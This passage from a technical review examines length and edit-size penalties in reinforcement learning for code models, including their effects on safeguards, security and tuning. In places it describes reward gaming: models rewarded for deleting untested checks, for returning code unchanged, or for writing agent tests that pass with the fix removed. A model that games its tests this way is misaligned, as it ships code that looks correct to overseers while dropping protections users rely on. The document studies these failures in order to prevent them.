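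Lost variety matters to anyone who samples several solutions and keeps the best. It can also slow later training, because a task on which every attempt fails gives GRPO no information about correctness. Sparing hard tasks from the penalty does not fully prevent the loss. The 3B model lost variety even though the penalty applied only when at least seven of eight repairs passed. Trainers can detect the problem by tracking pass@k along with pass@1, which fell by only 1.5 points.

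### Deleting what the tests do not check

Rewarding only programs that pass the tests protects only the behaviour the tests check. Suppose a passing program of length L receives a reward of 1 − λL and contains a block of length b that no test depends on. Deleting the block raises the reward by λb, whether it is clutter or an important safeguard. The highest-scoring program is the shortest one that passes the tests, and a stronger penalty strengthens the incentive to produce it.

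According to the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent". Goel and colleagues estimated how much they miss. In developers' own patches for SWE-bench Verified, 33% of the code blocks could each be removed on their own without making the tests fail. This figure pools the blocks from all patches, so it is higher than the average per patch. Of the untested blocks that the researchers probed further, 84% changed the program's behaviour. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, only about half of the blocks in the average developer patch were needed to pass the tests.

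Goel and colleagues automatically pruned agents' patches to see what happens when a tool deletes everything the tests allow. The tool undid one code block at a time and kept each removal if the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests still passed. It did not use the benchmark's tests for the task, because a real user would not have them. The researchers could run the tool on 2,495 patches, since most of the others had no test command that it could rerun.

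They also asked models to audit finished patches by justifying every change and dropping any they could not justify. Each model audited its own patches unless it was no longer available, in which case a related model did. The table uses their stricter check, which also counts an untested block as needed if it matches the developer's behaviour.

| | Pruning with the agent's tests | Pruning with the agent's and the repository's tests | Audit by the model |
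|---|---|---|---|
| Code blocks removed | 19.7% | 17.1% | 9.0% |
| Removed blocks that were unneeded (precision) | 39.6% | 46.3% | 65.7% |
| Unneeded blocks that were removed (recall) | 66.5% | 67.3% | 35.5% |
| Patches that still solve the task | 86.6% | 89.1% | 98.2% |

With both sets of tests, pruning removed two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of this needed code implemented behaviour that neither set tested. About one patch in nine no longer solved its task. Pruning with fewer tests did more damage. The tool also had a rule against deleting all of a patch's code. Without that rule, and with only the agent's tests, the share of patches that still worked fell from 86.6% to 84.3%, so some agents had written tests that passed even with the entire fix removed.

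Pruning resembles a strong penalty because both favour any deletion that leaves the tests passing. But pruning involves no training, so the 89.1% figure doesn't predict what training would do. A trained model can restructure its code as well as delete from it, whereas the tool could only delete from a finished patch. The model also has to rely on habits that worked on earlier tasks, instead of running the tests on each patch before deciding, as the tool could. Training usually uses the task's own tests, which cover the requested change better than the tests available to the tool. A trained model might therefore lose less needed code than the tool did, or it might drop a kind of safeguard from all its code because the training tests rarely rewarded it.

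The audit removed about 4% of the needed blocks, compared with about 10% for pruning with both sets of tests. It could also partly distinguish blocks that the tests could not. Among untested blocks, the models dropped 40.5% of those that made a change absent from the developer's patch, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's behaviour. This supports using a model as a grader alongside the tests, as Xiaomi did, although the audit missed nearly two thirds of the excess.

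Goel and colleagues suggest removing code that the tests do not need from example solutions before training models to imitate them. Like a length penalty, this treats untested code as unnecessary. Unless the filter also checks behaviour that the tests miss, it would remove some of the safeguards a developer would have written, and models would learn from examples without them.

Better tests reduce the problem for any kind of penalty. The Qwen Team used an agent to judge whether each training task's tests match its instructions, and discarded tasks with poor tests or unclear instructions. When the agent could consult example cases and the correct patch, its verdicts on the tests had a precision of 76% and a recall of 87% against human labels. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The team did not use a size penalty, but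 the filter should matter more with one, because the penalty rewards a model for exploiting every gap in the tests.

### Input validation and error handling

Input checks and error handlers are among the most common kinds of excess code, as Zhu and colleagues found in small repairs, but they are also among the most likely to be necessary and untested. A size penalty applies equally to the ones a program needs and the ones it can do without.

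Some checks never affect a function's result. Robeyns and Aitchison show two versions of a function that adds up the list items at certain positions. The model trained without a quality score wrote a version that handles the error for a position beyond the end of the list, although the function only collects positions within the list. The model trained with the score left out that handler but added an early return of 0 for an empty list, which the rest of the function would return anyway. Both checks are redundant, so a penalty that removed them would do no harm.

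Other checks matter only for certain inputs, and whether the code needs them depends on where the inputs come from. A check on text typed by a user is usually worth having, but the same check is redundant in an internal function that receives only text the program has already validated. A function's own tests cannot show whether the check is needed, because that depends on the code that calls the function.

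A penalty on edits and a penalty on program length can have opposite effects on existing checks. In the rounding example from Ke and colleagues, the original function has a branch for empty strings. The model trained with the edit penalty kept the branch, while the model trained on correctness alone dropped it in a ten-line rewrite. This branch is useless, because the function crashes on an empty string before reaching it, but the rewrite would have removed a working check in the same way. An edit penalty discourages such a rewrite because deleting a check counts as a change. A length penalty would favour the rewrite if the tests missed its error in rounding negative halves.

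A good reason to penalise the size of an edit to existing code, rather than the length of the result, is that it helps protect existing checks. But an edit penalty also discourages adding a check that the original lacked, which may be what is needed to fix a reported bug. A new program has no existing checks to protect, so any penalty on size discourages safeguards that the tests don't cover.

### Security

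Security depends heavily on code that ordinary tests do not run, because attackers choose inputs that those tests leave out. Kadam cites BaxBench, a benchmark that runs exploits against generated web back ends. The exploits succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs. In Kadam's own tests, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks from SusVibes, a benchmark based on real repositories.

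Training on tests alone can make code less secure even without a size penalty. Yao and colleagues studied SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects data and the program runs them. Training their 7B model only on whether its programs worked raised the share that passed the tests from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the share that passed the check for injection flaws fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. The check is deliberately strict and may raise false alarms, but it was equally strict before and after training. On a broader set of security tasks, the share of programs without detected flaws fell only from 39.0% to 34.8%, so the large drop may be specific to database queries.

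A length penalty would not necessarily make injection flaws more common, because the standard defence, passing the user's values to the database separately from the command, takes about as much code as the unsafe version. Other defences take extra code. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a model trained for both quality and correctness learned to convert a user's price limit to a number before using it. A length penalty would discourage that step unless a test or a security check rewarded it. No one seems to have trained a model with a length penalty and then measured the security of its code.

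Developers can protect such code by including security in the reward. With the combined reward, 85.9% of the 7B model's database programs worked and all of them passed the injection check. The same detector supplied both the reward and the final grade, so the perfect score may overstate the improvement. When Yao and colleagues replaced the detector with unit tests for security, 84.7% of the programs worked and 89.4% passed the check. A trainer who also wants short code could apply the size penalty only to programs that pass both the ordinary tests and a security check.

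A program can pass such a check and still be unsafe. Kadam found that techniques for secure code reduced the number of detected flaws far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure. Developers should therefore test the trained model's programs against real attacks before relying on a size penalty for code that handles untrusted input.

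## How is the strength of the penalty set?

Researchers set the strength of a conciseness penalty mostly by trial and error. In the most detailed comparison for code repair, a penalty worth at most 5% of the reward for a success removed most of the over-editing. A stronger penalty lowered the pass rate without making edits smaller. Which tasks the penalty covers and when it starts seem to matter mainly when the penalty is strong or also applies to failed attempts.

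### How strong

Ke and colleagues trained their 7B model on Python repairs with four combinations of penalty strength β and accuracy threshold α, and compared them with training on correctness alone. They tested each version on the same 164 functions, with 20 attempts per function. As before, a repair counts as small if it passes the tests and its edit is no larger than the reference repair.

| Threshold α | Strength β | One attempt passes | At least one of five passes | Small repairs | Passes with at most twice the reference edit |
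|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | none | 89.82% | 91.70% | 47.44% | 60.88% |
| 0 (no threshold) | 0.05 | 90.73% | 92.66% | 81.74% | 88.93% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.19% | 92.90% | 81.62% | 89.54% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.78% | 91.22% | 77.93% | 86.62% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.06% | 85.36% | 80.27% | 84.09% |

At a threshold of 0.8, raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the pass rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about four functions. Small repairs also became less common, both overall and as a share of passing repairs (from 90% to 88%). The stronger penalty therefore had no visible benefit, although each result comes from a single reported run.

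β cancels out when every repair in a group passes. Because the threshold of 0.8 requires at least seven passes out of eight, β makes a difference only when exactly one repair fails. Suppose four of the seven working repairs are small and three are equally large. The small ones then have an advantage 0.07 higher than the large ones at β = 0.05, and 0.39 higher at β = 0.25. Raising β therefore adds pressure only on programs that the model still sometimes gets wrong, which may be why the model made fewer successful repairs. A β of 0.01 might shrink edits almost as well as 0.05, because the pressure from groups without failures would be the same, but Ke and colleagues did not test it.

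Coefficients from different studies are not directly comparable, because each multiplies a different measure of size. The penalties can instead be compared by the share of a success's reward that they remove. In Ke and colleagues' reward, this share is at most 5%. Zhu and colleagues give a perfect repair 0.3 more reward than a failure. After training on correctness alone, repairs had an average excess edit distance of 0.189, and a repair with that distance would lose 63% of the 0.3 difference. The pass rate still rose in training with this penalty.

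Two penalties that differ more than tenfold in strength both worked on small repairs. Zhu and colleagues lacked the computing power to search thoroughly for the best settings, so a weaker penalty might have worked equally well. Penalty strength also matters less for repairs, because the shortest edit is usually the right one.

### On which tasks

Ke and colleagues argue that the model neglects correctness if the threshold is too low and never learns to make precise repairs if it is too high. Their results support the second claim. Training on correctness alone, which is equivalent to setting a threshold that no group can reach, produced far fewer small repairs.

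The first claim does not hold at β = 0.05. Removing the threshold lowered the pass rate from 91.19% to 90.73%, or by about 15 attempts out of 3,280, and made small repairs very slightly more common. The model trained without a threshold also passed more often than the one trained on correctness alone. A difference this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

The threshold hardly mattered because the penalty is capped. Suppose only two of eight repairs pass. At β = 0.05, the smaller one's advantage is about 0.05 higher than the larger one's, while both are about 2.3 higher than those of the failures. So even without a threshold, the training signal on a hard program comes almost entirely from whether the repair works.

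The threshold probably matters when the penalty is stronger. The run with a threshold of 0.5 and a β of 0.2 had a pass rate 3.7 points lower than the run with a threshold of 0.8 and a β of 0.25. Since the first run's penalty was slightly weaker, its lower threshold is the more likely cause. The comparison does not include a run with β = 0.25 and no threshold, which would have tested this directly.

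With a fixed threshold, the penalty also applies to more tasks as the model improves. If attempts are independent, a model that repairs a program half the time will pass at least seven of eight attempts in 4% of groups. The share is 50% for a program it repairs 80% of the time and 81% for one it repairs 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty would apply to 64% of groups for the program repaired half the time.

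Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings vary with the difficulty of the data, and they leave automatic tuning to later work. The settings probably vary partly because the threshold depends on the pass rate. This dependence may also help explain why the penalty achieved the least for the 3B model in Verilog. That model passed only about half of its attempts, so it would seldom have reached the threshold. A trainer could lower the threshold for such a model while keeping β small.

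### Which terms to include

Zhu and colleagues varied what their reward measured while keeping the model and tasks the same. Their full reward combines test results with edit size and has no complexity term.

| Reward | Repairs that pass | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
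| Full reward | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

A reward based only on edit size worked nearly as well as the full reward. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to their planted bugs, which a short edit can fix. A model that tries to fix the bug with a small edit will therefore usually find the intended repair.

This result would probably not carry over to other kinds of work. If the reward doesn't depend on the tests, returning the broken program unchanged scores slightly better than repairing it, because smaller edits score higher. With planted bugs the difference is tiny, since the reference repair covers only 1.7% of the average program in the main benchmark, and the model evidently did not learn to exploit it. But a new feature might need 50 added lines, and a reward based only on edit size would then strongly favour adding none.

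Adding complexity made the results worse than with either edit size alone or the full reward. Zhu and colleagues suspect that cognitive complexity is too coarse for such small repairs. For example, replacing "<" with "<=" leaves the score unchanged. When scores within a group do differ, they differ by at least one point, whereas excess edit distance is a fraction. If the two terms had similar weights, one extra branch would outweigh any realistic difference in edit size, so edit size, the more informative measure, would count for little in those groups.

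That explains the larger edits but not why complexity ended up higher than in the model trained on correctness alone. A complexity penalty should at least not increase complexity. The cause could be instability in a single training run.

### When to begin

The evidence on timing comes from penalties on whole responses, mostly in mathematics and logic. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, applying the length reward from Kimi k1.5 from the first step. Responses quickly shrank to very short outputs, and accuracy became unstable or fell. That reward also penalises long wrong answers, so the early start was only part of the problem.

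One way to delay the penalty is to tie it to accuracy. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *AALC*, add a small multiple of this length score to the correctness reward:

$$1 - \min\left(\left(\frac{A}{A^*}\right)^{k},\ \frac{\ell}{\ell_{\max}}\right)$$

Here A is the model's current accuracy on a set of validation problems, A* is a target accuracy, ℓ is the response's length and ℓ_max is the longest length allowed. The exponent k controls when the penalty begins. With k = 128, the first term in the brackets is about a millionth when accuracy is 90% of the target, 0.001 at 95% and 0.28 at 99%. While this term is close to zero, practically every response gets the same length score, so length has no effect on training. When accuracy is 99% of the target and ℓ_max is 1,000 tokens, responses longer than 276 tokens still get the same length score, and shorter ones get a higher score.

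In the default version, the target starts at 100%, and each update moves it a tenth of the way toward the best accuracy so far. If accuracy stalls at 70%, the target falls to about 74% after 20 updates, and the penalty begins to take effect. The method therefore delays the penalty without requiring any particular level of accuracy.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 73.9% correctly with an average of 288 tokens, compared with 73.0% and 395 tokens when trained on correctness alone. Setting k = 8 made the penalty take effect earlier, at around 45% of the target, which shortened responses further but lowered accuracy from 73% to 71%.

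Li, Luo and colleagues also tried five very small weights for the length score. A weight of 0.0000001 did not shorten responses enough, and 0.000001 gave the best results. At 0.00001, responses shrank by only about 30 more tokens, and accuracy dropped to 71%.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains why a weight as small as one millionth has any effect. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, their length scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the program adds one millionth to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An answer one standard deviation shorter than average then has an advantage of about 0.01 at the smallest weight, 0.09 at the middle one and 0.50 at the largest. This matches the pattern in the results, though training programs use different constants. If this explanation is right, the best weight depends partly on the constant the program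 adds, so another team cannot safely copy that weight.

AALC also scores the length of wrong answers, which is a drawback for code. Once the penalty is active, if every attempt in a group fails, the shortest one gets the highest reward. Anyone who used its schedule for code would need to apply the length score only to programs that pass.

Yuan and colleagues include that restriction in their "lazy length penalty", which has three conditions. The penalty applies only to correct responses. It does not apply to responses within 200 tokens of the shortest correct one in the group, a tolerance much like the penalty-free allowance that Kim and colleagues give their coding agent. It switches off whenever the current batch's accuracy falls more than five percentage points below the best so far.

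When the penalty is on, a correct response within the tolerance earns a bonus of 0.5. A longer correct response is scored as in the Kimi k1.5 reward, except that the scale runs from the shortest to the longest correct response in the group. If these are 400 and 1,200 tokens long, a 600-token response, which is within the tolerance, gets 0.5, a 700-token response gets 0.125, and the longest gets −0.5.

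The last condition is meant to delay the penalty until accuracy has settled, but the penalty can be active earlier. The first batch's accuracy is always the best so far, and accuracy that rises smoothly stays near its best. In practice, the penalty was often off early in training, apparently because accuracy still varied a lot from batch to batch.

The table compares this method on the logic puzzles with training for correctness alone and with adding the Kimi reward in a second stage.

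| Training method | Puzzles solved | Average tokens per response during training | Tokens per response at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi reward in a second stage | 82% | 1,477 (first stage) | 763 |
| Lazy penalty | 93% | 889 | 535 |

Delaying the penalty until a second stage was safe but saved nothing during the first, when the model wrote its longest responses. In three mathematics set-ups, the lazy penalty shortened responses during training by 11 to 33%, and average accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.7 points. The large gain in accuracy may therefore be specific to the puzzles.

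Yuan and colleagues also added the conditions one at a time. Restricting the penalty to correct responses alone prevented the worst collapse, and the other two conditions made training steadier. Leaving the penalty on regardless of accuracy shortened responses but could lower accuracy. Setting the tolerance to zero could also lower accuracy. Tolerances of 100, 200 and 300 tokens worked about equally well, so the tolerance does not need to be tuned precisely.

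*Beyond the Verdict* trains an agent to judge programs and look for inputs that break them, alternating between phases with and without a length penalty. In the penalty phases, a run loses 0.6 if its reward is at least 0.9, at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward, and the run is longer than the upper quartile of lengths among those top runs. Suppose eight of 16 runs score 1 and the rest score 0. The two longest successes drop to 0.4, which is still above every failure. The training subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the six shorter successes get an advantage of +0.575, the two longest −0.025 and the failures −0.425. In this example, the penalty stops training from encouraging the longest successes but barely discourages them.

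The conditions adapt to each group, but the researchers set the schedule by hand. They switched the penalty on when the reward stopped rising, for three phases of 20 steps each, starting at steps 90, 160 and 230. They chose this schedule after a run with the penalty always on. In that run, success peaked when the median response had shrunk from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, then fell from 62.3% to 59.1% as the median shrank further to 12,900.

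The early shortening helped partly because long runs had been exceeding the time limit. Once those timeouts had nearly disappeared, further shortening cut into useful work. The comparison shows that the permanent penalty went on too long, but not that alternating phases are better than a weaker penalty or stopping at the peak.

None of these schedules has a direct counterpart in the experiments on edit size. Ke and colleagues rely on their threshold, which delays the penalty separately for each program, and Zhu and colleagues describe no delay. Both started with models that could already repair many of the programs, so there was less early learning to disrupt. A delay seems more worthwhile for a model that starts out failing most of its tasks. In code, however, small repairs can become rare before the penalty begins.

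### A tuning procedure

The procedure in the table combines steps from these studies with some that none of them took. It assumes a pass-or-fail gate, so short solutions that fail earn no reward.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Set aside tasks for tuning, separate from those for the final test | Used in *Beyond the Verdict* to choose among versions of the model |
| Train a baseline on correctness alone, with the same data and number of steps | Used by Ke and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues |
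| Train with several strengths | Used by Ke and colleagues, Kaduri and colleagues and Li, Luo and colleagues |
| Include strengths that look too weak, and repeat the best runs | Inferred |
| Plot success and size together | Zhu and colleagues plotted both during training; using the plot to choose a strength is inferred |
| Compare size only on tasks that both models solve | Used by Zhong and colleagues for trained models, and by Zhu and colleagues for reasoning settings |
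| Run hidden tests that played no part in the reward | Inferred for size penalties; Goel and colleagues checked pruned patches in a similar way |
| Measure pass@k as well as pass@1 | Used by Ke and colleagues |
| Count outputs that leave the code unchanged | Used by Zhong and colleagues |
| Test unrelated coding ability | Used by Zhu and colleagues |

For example, in the results of Ke and colleagues, the baseline passes 89.82% of the time and makes small repairs in 47.44% of attempts. Suppose the trainer decides in advance to accept a loss of at most one percentage point in the pass rate. The run with β = 0.2 loses almost five points, which is too much. The run with β = 0.25 slightly exceeds the limit, and it has fewer successes and fewer small repairs than both runs with β = 0.05. Those two runs are too close to tell which is better, and both also beat the baseline when the model gets five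 attempts. The next runs should use weaker penalties, such as 0.01 and 0.02, to find where edits begin to grow again.

This example also shows why the penalty should be tuned on separate tasks. Ke and colleagues compared their settings on the same 164 functions they used for their main results. If they chose the settings from that comparison, the main results will look slightly better than they should.

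Confirming a small difference in pass rate takes many tasks. Suppose a trainer tests two models once on each of 400 tasks, and on 5% of the tasks one model passes and the other fails. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.1 percentage points, so a drop of two points could be chance. Taking several attempts per task reduces the noise from sampling, but only repeating the training shows how much the result varies between runs.

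Comparing edit size only on tasks that both models solve also avoids mistaking a failed task for a reduction in edit size. Suppose the baseline solves four tasks with excess edit distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, for an average of 0.19. The penalised model makes identical repairs to the first three and fails the fourth. Its average over the tasks it solves falls to 0.06, although none of its repairs is smaller. On the three tasks that both models solve, the difference is zero.

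The remaining checks are for failures that the pass rate and average size don't reveal. Hidden tests should include unusual inputs and errors. If the model fails these tests more often than the baseline does, the trainer should add such cases to the training tests before changing the penalty's strength, because even a weak penalty rewards deleting code that no test covers. A rise in unchanged outputs suggests that the model is getting partial credit for doing nothing, and a fall in pass@k suggests that it has stopped trying different repairs.

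A trainer should also repeat the sweep when the mix of tasks changes. A strength that suits one-line repairs may be too high for new features, where the code has to grow and a shorter version is more likely to be incomplete. No study has compared the best strength for the two kinds of task.
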